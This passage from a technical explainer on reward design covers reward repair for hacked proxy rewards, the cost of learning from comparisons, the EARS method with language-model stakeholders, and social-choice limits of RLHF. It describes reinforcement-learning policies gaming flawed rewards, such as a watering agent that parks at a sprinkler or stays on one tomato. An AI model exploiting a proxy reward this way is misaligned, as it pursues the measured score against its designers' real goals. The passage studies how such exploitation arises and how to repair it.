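*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* explains the second part as a way to keep the policy in familiar situations, where the proxy and the true reward still agree. A large β limits the policy to roughly what the reference can do, while a small β lets it exploit the proxy again. Two hybrid methods combined this constraint with preferences, one learning a reward from scratch and the other learning a correction. All preference-based methods received the same number of comparisons per round.

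For the constrained methods, the researchers picked the distance measure and β by looking at the true reward, an advantage no real designer would have. They also tuned the reward networks of every method, including repair, on comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. A town could not produce such runs, so all of these methods would probably score somewhat lower there than in the published results.

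### Results in the four tasks

The original results are averages over three independent runs of the whole procedure, each with a different random seed. The table shows repair's results after its second update.

| Task | Comparisons used by then | Repair against its competitors | Penalty whose removal did most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | 12,482 | ahead of all | on correctly ranked pairs |
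| Insulin dosing | 3,042 | ahead of all | on preferred runs |
| Highway merging | 722 | level with RLHF from scratch | neither |
| Tomato watering | 722 | ahead of all | neither |

By the end of the budget, repair matched or beat every competitor in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. They also outperformed the constrained policies that used the proxy alone. Constraining each round's policy to stay near the previous round's policy, instead of the original reference, did not help the hybrids much.

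Three seeds are few for methods whose results vary so much, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six. They dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the rest. Repair was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round in every task except the highway, and no competitor was significantly better than repair once the first comparisons were available. "At least one round" is a lenient standard, because each round is another chance to find a difference. Outside the tomato task, the nine-seed results also cover fewer rounds. More convincingly, repair's average was at least as high as every competitor's in every task and in every round from the second onwards.

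Another experiment may explain the highway tie. With the repair loss, the residual method and its constrained hybrid matched repair on the highway but fell behind in the other three tasks. The highway reward seems easy to fix once the loss is right, whichever pairs the algorithm selects. In the reverse experiment, repair with the ordinary loss was less stable and reached lower returns in all four tasks. So both the new loss and the comparisons with the reference policy contribute to repair's advantage.

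### Why the other methods failed

Policies trained by RLHF from scratch often improved after one round and got worse after the next. In the tomato task, the researchers could see why. The respondent had always preferred runs that visited more tomatoes, and after 1,800 comparisons the network had learned to reward standing on a tomato. The resulting policy walked to one tomato and stayed there, although only the first visit earns true reward. In a simulator, a researcher can check the true return and discard such a round, but a designer working with real stakeholders couldn't measure the true return and might well stop at a bad round.

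Two variants of RLHF used better exploration methods than the one in the main test. One began by training a policy to reach as many different situations as possible, and the other rewarded the policy for visiting situations where the reward estimate was uncertain. Repair still performed better than both at the start, except on the highway, where the second variant matched it after one batch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that wide exploration helps little when most of what it finds is bad. For example, most ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, and seeing many of them reveals little about good treatment.

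The residual method got stuck near the sprinkler. Its first policy went straight there, passing three tomatoes on the way in some runs, and the respondent preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes. The correction therefore raised the reward in that corner of the grid, and the next policy went back there, so the comparisons never included the tomatoes in the top half.

This failure is surprising given the method's original results. Cao and colleagues tested it on simulated robot arms and walking robots, where it learned faster than the same algorithms without a prior reward. In the tasks where they checked, policies trained only on the prior reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those trained on the corrected reward reached 100%. Success reached 100% even when the prior's sign was reversed, because the network learned to invert it. When 10% of the simulated answers were wrong,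 the robot pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts, against 16.0% without the prior reward. At 15% wrong, the rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the proxies explain the difference. A robot that earns reward for moving its hand towards the button makes progress on the real task from the start, but a robot parked at a sprinkler does not. If so, the choice between the two methods depends on how badly the current policy behaves, though the reversed prior gives some reason to doubt this.

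Cao and colleagues also ran a small experiment with people. Five volunteers gave 400 answers about a simulated robot opening a window, and the residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than the competing method. The interface showed each clip's cumulative reward above the animation as a loose guide, which may have steered the answers. The volunteers had no stake in how the robot behaved, so the experiment is evidence about learning from small amounts of human feedback, not about stakeholders' wishes.

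### When the conditions change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested repair with a respondent who answers more randomly. They divided every difference in return in the Bradley–Terry formula by a temperature. At a temperature of 2, a respondent who would otherwise judge a pair correctly 90% of the time does so only 75% of the time. Repair was unaffected at 1.1 and did worse at 2. They ran this test only in the tomato task, so it is unclear how much noise repair can tolerate in the other three.

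The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little. Performance was largely unchanged when a randomly initialised network replaced it. It seems to matter more that the reference policy reaches situations that the exploiting policy does not. A random policy is easy to run in a simulator, but clinicians would not give real patients random doses to get a comparison, and in a real town the comparison would have to come from past practice or a model.

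Other experiments used proxies that break the assumption that the proxy gives too much reward. In the tomato task, a proxy that penalised three of the nine tomatoes took more comparisons to repair, but the policy eventually came close to the best possible. On the highway, a proxy without any reward for speed needed a single round. The pandemic version is a weaker test than it appears. It makes the penalty for critical illness 20 times smaller, which can only raise the reward, so it still fits the paper's definition of an overly optimistic proxy.

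The original insulin proxy is a better example, since it penalises the spending that good treatment requires, and repair still did best there. However, repair failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when the proxy was a random network. The paper recommends learning a reward from scratch if the designer has no informative one.

A repaired reward should also work when it is reused. The researchers trained new policies with different seeds on the final rewards from the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks, and the results were again near-optimal. Training for longer than during the repair helped in the pandemic task and did no harm in the highway task. In the insulin task, performance eventually declined, presumably because longer training exposed remaining faults in the reward that no comparison had covered. The researchers advise using the same number of training steps as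 during the repair. This is sensible, but it means that longer training, like a larger network, may require asking stakeholders again.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first two theorems limit cumulative regret, the total shortfall in true return, compared with the best policy, of the policies that the algorithm runs while it is learning. They require returns that are a weighted sum of d known features and a respondent who follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the algorithm also knows how the environment works, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms:

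regret after T rounds ≤ C₁ × (κ√λ × W + κ√d + B × W × √d) × √(T × d)

B and W are upper limits on the size of the features and the weights, and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimates. The limit on the total shortfall grows only with √T, the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit on the average shortfall per round. The second theorem gives a limit with the same √T growth for an unknown environment. Up to constants, both limits equal those of an earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy, so the theorems do not show that starting from a proxy reduces the number of comparisons needed.

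The algorithm keeps a list of all policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. If comparing its usual two policies would be much less informative than comparing the most informative pair on the list, it compares that pair instead. C₁ sets how much less informative the usual pair may be before this safeguard applies. No one can compute such a list for the neural networks in the four tasks, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turned the safeguard off by setting C₁ to zero. The regret bounds therefore don't cover the version they tested.

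They ran the full version on three tiny random problems, each with six situations, three actions and 729 possible policies. In the second half of the 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds, as predicted. To get this result, they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because the algorithm never rules out any policy when the margin is too wide. The result therefore supports the reasoning in the proof but not its constants.

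A third theorem concerns the version without the safeguard. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. This theorem supposes that the respondent never errs and judges each run by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, so that bad luck doesn't count against a run. The argument has three steps:

- The new policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its actions falls short, and none of its runs looks worse than any reference run.
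- The repaired reward agrees with all the respondent's answers, and these include comparisons between exactly these two policies, because the policy has not changed since the last round. The same order therefore holds under the true reward.
- If no run of the new policy is truly worse than any run of the reference, the new policy's expected return is at least as high.

This theorem covers the experiments only in part, because the simulated respondent judged by returns and made errors, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard it as covering them. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy, and is very weak when that policy is random.

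Repair can stop too early. Suppose the proxy gives four lockdown plans, A to D, scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4, while their true scores are 1, 5, 3 and 9, and C is the reference. The first policy picks A, the respondent prefers C, and the correction lowers A's score below C's. The next policy picks B, which is better than C. The proxy already ranks B above C, so there is nothing to correct, and the policy stays with B although D is the best plan. If the proxy had scored D at 8 and B at 4, the next policy would have picked D after the same answer.

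Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case of this favourable kind that can have any number of options. With 100 options, repair needs one comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes 50 on average to expose the bad option. The case proves that repair can need far fewer comparisons, though the proxy's error is located exactly where it favours repair.

### The cost of comparisons instead of rewards

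Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from preferences takes no more interaction with the environment than learning from rewards, although someone has to answer the comparison questions. One would expect preferences to be harder to learn from, because they can be worked out from the rewards but don't reveal the rewards directly.

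Their method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the respondent. The interface keeps all reward functions that fit the respondent's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a run, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same difference in return between that run and one fixed baseline run. If they do, it returns that difference without querying the respondent. If they don't, the respondent compares the run with the baseline many times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons the run wins into a difference in return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 88% means a difference of about 2. The interface then discards the reward functions that don't fit this difference.

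For a small problem with S situations, A actions and H steps per run, in which the respondent compares single steps, the costs grow like this:

runs in the environment: H³ × S × A / ε²

questions to the respondent: H² × S² × A² / (α² × ε²)

Here ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. The first line is the same as for the algorithm with direct rewards. With 20 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps, the first line comes to 80,000/ε² and the second to 640,000/(α² × ε²). Both are upper limits with constants left out, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many questions a study would need. Even so, they show that the saving is in computer time. In a consultation, people's time is the scarce resource, so the second line is the main concern.

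α is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible differences in return. The slope is about 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.0025 at a difference of 6. Since the number of questions depends on 1/α², a range of 6 instead of 2 multiplies the limit by about 1,800. When one option wins nearly every time, further wins barely show whether it is slightly or vastly better. The κ in the repair theorem is the reciprocal of such a slope, about 405 at a difference of 6.

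Later proofs suggest that some of this inefficiency came from the older methods rather than from using preferences. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents what it describes as the first algorithm whose bound on the data needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same guarantee for learning from comparisons as for learning from a single reward at the end of each run. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct rewards in bandits, which are repeated choices without later consequences. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) introduces a method that chooses informative questions in batches,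 which several people could answer at once. The method was competitive with learning from rewards after a small number of comparisons.

These guarantees depend on respondents making a particular kind of error. Wang and colleagues show that if the respondent always picks the better run, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose a mild outbreak is worth 10, a severe one 0 and a moderate one either 4 or 6. An infallible respondent ranks the three in the same order in both cases. But a policy with equal chances of a mild or severe outbreak is worth 5 on average, so a policy that always leads to a moderate outbreak is better only if that outbreak is worth 6. The Bradley–Terry model solves this problem by assuming that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the difference in value. The best policy can also be impossible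 to identify if the designer doesn't know exactly how the frequency of mistakes depends on that difference, as is normal with real people.

The interface also needs many independent answers to the same question. A resident who has just compared two lockdowns will probably repeat her first answer when asked again. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about having one evaluator rank many copies of the same two items. Asking many different residents would produce varied answers, but the interface could then wrongly treat their disagreement as near-indifference, as ordinary RLHF can.

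## Simulation experiments on writing a reward function before any policy runs

Reward repair relies on bad runs, which use only computer time in a simulator. With real patients or a real town, people would have to live through a bad run before anyone could object to it. Using records of past decisions is safer, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) builds its comparison questions from such records. But a reward model also needs examples of bad behaviour, and records of careful medical practice probably contain few.

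Researchers can also ask users about behaviour that never happened. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a model of how an environment responds to actions and use it to make up runs. A simulated user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Some of the runs have the highest predicted reward, which lets the user catch reward hacking before a policy learns it, and others have the lowest, which helps to find dangers. In a navigation task, the resulting policy never entered an unsafe state, while policies from the competing methods failed 75% of the time. The method still needs data from the environment, which Reddy and colleagues collected by taking random actions. They suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, which would be preferable in a hospital.

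### How EARS builds a reward

In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which collects preferences without running anything in the environment. It starts from a short description of the task and the code that defines what the policy can observe.

In the first stage, one language model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro for both roles. Following a fixed sequence of prompts, the models list objectives that people might have, drop those that cannot be measured from the observations, and write each remaining one as a short Python function, called a reward feature. The number of features is not set in advance. The models also guess a range for each feature's total over a whole run. For example, a feature that lies between 0 and 1 at every step has a total between 0 and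 192 over the 192 steps of the pandemic task.

The second stage finds a weight for each feature. The reward for a step is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w_d × feature_d

A feature can itself be a complicated formula, such as the stage raised to the power 1.5, and only the way the features combine has to be this simple. Adding up the rewards over a run gives the same formula with totals in place of single values:

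return = w₁ × total₁ + w₂ × total₂ + … + w_d × total_d

The return therefore depends only on the totals, so an imagined trajectory can be just a list of totals. The algorithm draws each total at random from its range, without working out which actions would produce it.

### Two imagined epidemics

Suppose the stakeholder's true reward is the pandemic formula without the political cost. It subtracts 10 for each unit of critical illness (the critically ill fraction of the population, added up over all steps) and 0.1 for each unit of strictness (one step at the strictest stage). The number of stage changes is the same in all three of these imagined outcomes, so it drops out:

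| Outcome | Total critical illness | Total strictness | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 100 | −12 |
| B | 1.0 | 50 | −15 |
| C | 0.6 | 50 | −11 |

In a town of 1,000, about one person is critically ill at any time under A, about five under B and about three under C. A has twice as much restriction as the other two.

The stakeholder prefers A to B. The penalties for illness (a) and strictness (b) are unknown to the algorithm. Preferring A means that 0.2a + 100b is less than 1.0a + 50b, so a is more than 62.5 times b. If the stakeholder then prefers C to A, a must be less than 125 times b. These two answers together put the ratio of a to b between 62.5 and 125, and the true ratio is 100.

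The algorithm tries to choose pairs that narrow the possibilities quickly. For a respondent who makes no mistakes, it considers all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds the smallest and largest possible difference in return between the two outcomes:

informativeness = largest difference − smallest difference, if one is positive and the other negative

informativeness = 0, otherwise

After the first answer, the return of A minus the return of C is 0.4a − 50b. If both penalties lie between 0 and 1, this can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4, so the pair scores 0.8. Comparing A with an outcome that has 1.8 units of illness and 50 of strictness scores zero. That outcome is worse than B, and the stakeholder has already preferred A to B. (The real algorithm allows weights between −1 and 1, so it must also learn that illness is bad.)

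For a respondent who makes Bradley–Terry errors, EARS trains ten small networks on the answers and picks the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most. It then fits one set of linear weights to all the answers with cross-entropy loss.

### Results with ground-truth labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks, with two ground-truth rewards for each. They scored each learned reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely its ranking of trajectories matches the ground truth's. With 2,000 noisy labels from the ground truth, EARS scored 0.73 on the pandemic reward with the political cost and 0.94 on the one without it. It scored 0.74 on the insulin health reward, 0.71 on the insulin cost reward and 0.90 on average highway speed. These scores are averages over three repetitions.

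The alternative was to ask the language model to write the reward function directly. For the pandemic reward with the political cost, this scored near zero with no description of the goal and −0.14 with a detailed description generated from the reward's own code. Direct writing did very well on average highway speed, scoring perfectly with the detailed description, presumably because that goal takes one line of code.

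The labels in this experiment are not fully independent of the test. The ground-truth formulas score individual steps, so they cannot rank a list of imagined totals. The researchers therefore fitted a second function that turns totals into preferences, using the ground-truth ranking of the same 500 trajectories on which they later scored the learned reward. EARS itself never sampled the environment, but the simulated respondent's answers contained information from the test that a real stakeholder could not supply.

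Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS with two methods that learn from real trajectories. EARS needed far fewer labels than offline RLHF, which fits a neural network to trajectories recorded beforehand, and it mostly matched or beat a method that ranks trajectories by their total observations. Both methods had the advantage of trajectories from policies trained on the true reward. However, the paper's appendix describes an offline RLHF network that takes all the observations from every step as a single input. For a pandemic trajectory, that would be about 60,000 numbers, so it is not surprising that a few thousand labels were too few.

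When the researchers skipped the conversation about features and drew imagined totals for the raw observations instead, the score fell from 0.94 to about zero on the simpler pandemic reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on insulin cost. Most raw observations are irrelevant to the goal, and the algorithm wasted questions on them because their weights were uncertain.

### Results with language-model labels

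In a second experiment, a language model read a description of the stakeholder's goals and labelled the imagined pairs. This avoids the problem with the test trajectories. The table shows the scores with the detailed descriptions:

| Ground-truth reward | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
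| Insulin, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway: speed, spacing and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The gain is large for insulin and small or absent on the highway. The low pandemic score may come partly from the detailed description, which says that tightening is costly when infections are "negligible or very low". It leaves out the 0.5% threshold and the squared penalty that determine the cost, so a model has to guess both.

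The more realistic descriptions, which contain no numbers, gave similar results for insulin health, where EARS scored 0.85 and direct writing 0.27. On the highway reward that combines speed, spacing and smoothness, EARS scored about zero, below the 0.27 for direct writing. That description calls safety "the absolute baseline" and warns against tailgating, but the formula gives unsafe spacing only a tenth of the weight of speed. A conscientious reader would therefore answer differently from the formula, which is hard to call the reader's failure. Real officials may also write descriptions that do not match the weights they would choose.

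Neither experiment shows that EARS beats ordinary reward design by language models, because the researchers removed those methods' usual revision cycle, in which a policy trains on the model's reward and the model then revises the reward based on the policy's behaviour. Stone and Sherstan (2025) used such a cycle, along with some human feedback, to produce racing policies for the game Gran Turismo 7 that were competitive with a champion-level program. EARS is for settings where that cycle is too dangerous or expensive.

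Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained no policies on the rewards that EARS produced. They say that training takes a lot of resources in these tasks, and that the coefficient covers the ranking of all the sampled trajectories, not only the best ones. That is a fair reason to use the coefficient, but not to skip training policies. In the tomato task, a reward that ranks ordinary runs correctly can still lead a newly trained policy to go to the sprinkler, and a reward that nobody has used to train a policy could have a similar fault.

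### Shi and Knox's procedure for non-experts

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), published a month before EARS, divides the work similarly but replaces much of the guessing with explicit algorithms. Its premise is that reward design is largely restricted to experts, which may be too pessimistic. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people without AI expertise could specify and interpret rewards as well as they could goals, although they strongly preferred goals.

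The designer starts with a list of objectives and asks why each one matters. For a navigation system, the list might include avoiding traffic and avoiding construction. Both matter because they save time, so "minimize time" replaces them. Each such fundamental objective then needs at least one outcome variable, a measurable quantity such as trip duration in seconds. If an objective has no direct measure, EARS drops it, whereas Shi and Knox recommend breaking it into parts that do. For loneliness in a lockdown, one part could be the number of days without visitors, provided the simulator tracks visits.

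The list is usually too long, so the next step is to find a cheaper set of variables that still represents it. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A chosen set covers a variable if it contains that variable or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose restrictions affect lost school days, and restrictions and infections affect shop income. Measuring lost school days costs 3, shop income 4, restrictions 1 and infections 2. Measuring the two outcomes directly costs 7, but measuring restrictions and infections covers both for 3, since those are their only causes in the graph.

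Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the required variables exactly when it blocks every path that leads to them from a variable without causes. Finding the cheapest set is then the same problem as finding the cheapest cut through a network of pipes, which standard algorithms solve quickly even for large graphs. The proof assumes a known causal graph. For cases where the graph may not be known, Shi and Knox offer a simpler procedure that replaces expensive variables with cheaper causes one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee the best result.

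The proof also doesn't address whether a linear reward can use the information in the chosen features. If schools close only from stage 3, the restriction stage determines the lost school days, but a single weight on the stage number cannot express a parent's view that stages 1 and 2 are harmless and stage 3 is terrible. Moving from outcomes back to their causes also partly undoes the first step, which was meant to avoid rewarding means rather than ends.

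For the weights, each comparison rules out part of the remaining possibilities, as in the example with the two epidemics. The algorithm constructs a pair of outcomes whose answer will cut the remaining region roughly in half. The number of questions then grows like this:

questions: n × log(n × R / ε)

Here n is the number of weights, R is the starting size of the region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With four weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to about 24, leaving out a constant factor. Shi and Knox take this bound from earlier mathematics on cutting regions. EARS used 1,000 answers from its error-free respondents, so a method that came near the bound would save people many hours.

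The bound holds only if every answer is right. Each new question concerns something the earlier answers left open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that the procedure cannot detect a mistake. If the stakeholder had carelessly chosen B over A, the algorithm would have inferred that illness counts less than 62.5 times as much as strictness. All later questions would have concerned ratios below 62.5, so the algorithm could not have found the true ratio of 100. Repeating a few questions would guard against such mistakes with little effort. Two residents who disagree pose the same problem, since the region that satisfies both may be empty.

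Shi and Knox report no experiments, with people or simulated respondents. The cover result is proved and the number of questions follows from known theory, but they have not tested whether a non-expert can work through the steps.

### A language model in the stakeholder's role

If the conversation between the language models leaves out a feature, no later comparison in EARS can add it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the prompts to bring out different objectives that people may have, and they left the model's randomness at its normal setting so that the suggestions would vary. A human stakeholder can also describe the goals at the start. However, the researchers did not compare the resulting features with a list from affected people. Their ground-truth rewards could not have revealed a missing feature either, because each has only a few terms, all of which the simulator can calculate.

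Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), tested language models on this kind of task. They took six published decision problems for which experienced analysts had developed objectives, asked GPT-4o Mini for its own list, and rated the lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median rating was 6.25 for being easy to understand but only 2.75 for completeness. For the evacuation of large buildings, the model left out the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort, which are the subject of two of the three terms in one of the highway rewards.

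Asking for a complete list barely helped. When Simon and Siebert combined step-by-step guidance with an expert's critique, the lists became shorter and less repetitive. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one problem and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other. The most complete lists were for military energy decisions, probably because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents that could have been in the model's training data. If so, a model may produce the least complete lists for people whose concerns nobody has written down.

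GPT-4o Mini is a small, old model, and Gemini 3 might do better, although the main findings also held for larger models of the time. The comparison is also demanding. Ralph Keeney, who developed the method behind the expert lists, thought both evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create". So one resident might do no better than the model, but a consultation can include hundreds of residents, and only one of them needs to mention the rescuers.

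Language models that answer comparisons on people's behalf can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to predict people's choices between pairs of policies were right about 70–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal or college-educated. Asking more questions doesn't remove this kind of error, because the error can shift the weights away from the same groups' preferences every time. *Synthetic social data* (2025) adds that vulnerable groups, such as linguistic minorities and low-income communities, are often the least represented in the training data.

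A more detailed description of the person may not be enough to fix this. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), models failed to predict the results of 29 preference tests that organisations had run on visual designs, even with detailed personas and a reasoning model. Taste in visual design differs from views on lockdowns, but the result is a reason not to trust a persona just because it sounds plausible. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) also warns that simulating people can create an illusion of involvement while silencing the real ones.

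A more modest use of simulated stakeholders is to prepare for consulting real ones. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026), students interviewed both invited people and an automated stakeholder about what a software system should do. They tended to prefer the people, but some suggested practising on the automated one first. For reward features, Simon and Siebert recommend having people brainstorm before they see the model's list, so that the list doesn't limit their thinking. EARS could work this way with little change, since its second stage accepts features from any source.

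### Outcomes that could not happen

Some imagined outcomes are impossible because EARS draws each total independently and sets every feature to zero except the one or two that differ. For example, if stage changes are a separate feature, outcome A has a total strictness of 100 and no stage changes. But a town that stays at one stage for 192 steps can only have a total strictness of 0, 24, 68, 125 or 192.

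Excluding stage changes from the question makes no difference to a formula, since whatever the two outcomes share cancels out. But a person may imagine stage changes anyway to make sense of an outcome, and so judge a different outcome from the one described. Totals also leave out timing. In a town of 1,000 whose hospital has room for 10, a total illness of 0.6 could mean three critically ill people throughout the run, or 30 for 20 steps. Most residents would surely care which, but the reward treats the two as equal unless the conversation has produced a feature for hospital overload.

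The ranges can also be unrealistic. If the language model gives the critically ill fraction its full range of 0 to 1 at each step, a typical imagined epidemic has half the population in critical condition from start to finish. The model is prompted to give likely values, which should prevent the worst cases, but the method doesn't check these estimates against data.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that preferences about impossible outcomes can still help to find the weights, and the scores with simulated respondents support this. They propose a study with subject specialists to find out whether people can reason about such outcomes. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the imagined outcomes closer to familiar ones. Reddy and colleagues had already built a similar adjustment into their method, with a setting that makes the invented runs more realistic but the questions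 less informative. In EARS, even a rough simulator could filter out the impossible combinations before anyone judged them, although someone would first have to build it.

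## Mathematical results on combining conflicting preferences

When residents disagree about lockdowns, no single reward function fits everyone's answers, so any method that produces one policy has to use some rule to settle the disagreement. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions, has results about such rules dating back more than two centuries. These results apply even to ordinary RLHF, though its designers may not think of it as a form of voting.

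### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any value.

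Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer a strict lockdown, then a mild lockdown, then no restrictions. The other 40 prefer the mild lockdown, then no restrictions, then the strict lockdown. The last column shows the returns that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from their comparisons, with the lowest return set to zero.

| Plan | Preferred to strict | Preferred to mild | Preferred to none | Borda count | Fitted return |
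|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Mild | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| None | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The strict plan is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the others in a majority vote, but the fitted reward ranks the mild plan first. The model predicts that 42% of residents prefer the strict plan to the mild one, but 60% do. If the designers had left out the plan without restrictions, which is nobody's first choice, the strict plan would have won. One can defend the mild plan, since nobody ranks it last. But whoever chooses which trajectories to compare can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

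When a reward is a weighted sum of a few features, some rankings cannot be produced by any choice of weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that Bradley–Terry fitting and its broad generalisations fail basic requirements of social choice in this setting. One requirement they study is Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates this requirement less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting. The comparison with elections also has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible outputs in RLHF form a vast continuous space and the model changes as data comes in.

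Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but may deprive poorer students of their best chance of affording college. Fitting the comparisons more accurately would not fully solve this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that comparisons do not contain enough information to maximise a diverse population's average utility perfectly, even if every person follows the Bradley–Terry model.

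### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

No voting rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options does not depend on what people think of a third.
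- The collective ranking is transitive, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- There is no dictator whose preferences always prevail.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI systems democratically. This is true in that several rules are defensible. But the theorem rules out only meeting all of its conditions at once, and a community can decide which one to give up.

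The second condition is the easiest to do without. Borda count violates it, as the lockdown example shows, but a resident's view of a third plan may indicate how strongly she feels about the first two. The theorem also assumes that the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, which Mishra omits from the list of Arrow's conditions. If residents differ only in how strict they want the lockdown to be, and each likes a plan less the further it is from their ideal, majority voting produces no contradictions. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so the proof does not apply to a rule that compares the sizes of different people's gains and losses.

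Mishra's own example shows what can go wrong without such restrictions. In it, 30% of the raters rank three trajectories X, Y, Z, another 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Then 55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X, so every trajectory loses to another one. Counting only first choices makes Y the winner. Dropping Z, which has the fewest first choices, and transferring its votes makes X the winner with 55%. (Mishra's text gives these two winners the wrong way round, but it is right that the outcome depends on the rule.)

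One way to resolve the cycle is to choose by lottery. Suppose the system picks X half the time, Y 40% of the time and Z 10% of the time. X beats Y by 10 percentage points and loses to Z by 40, so its average margin against the lottery is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 0. The average margins for Y and Z are also 0, so nothing beats the lottery. This rule is called maximal lotteries. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment*, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) implements it for language models, which it trains on pairwise preferences without the Bradley–Terry assumption. A lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times better than a town that draws once and has to keep the result.

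Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights. Sen proved that if at least two people each have a private matter that they alone should decide, no rule can guarantee both those rights and Pareto optimality for all possible preferences. In Mishra's example, rater A ranks three chatbot outputs 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A has the right to choose between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3. As printed, the example contains no conflict, because output 2 respects both rights and no other output is better for both raters. There would be a conflict if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3. A's right would then exclude 1, B's right would exclude 3, and Pareto optimality would exclude 2 because both raters prefer 1 to 2.

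Mishra infers from this theorem that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That goes too far, since the theorem proves only that conflicts arise for some preferences. The theorem also has little bearing on lockdowns, because no resident has a private right to decide the restriction stage for the whole town. Mishra's advice that developers should publish the voting rule they use is sensible even without either theorem.

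### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number, which the policy then maximises. Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and policy B gives them 4 each:

| Welfare function | Policy A (9, 1) | Policy B (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
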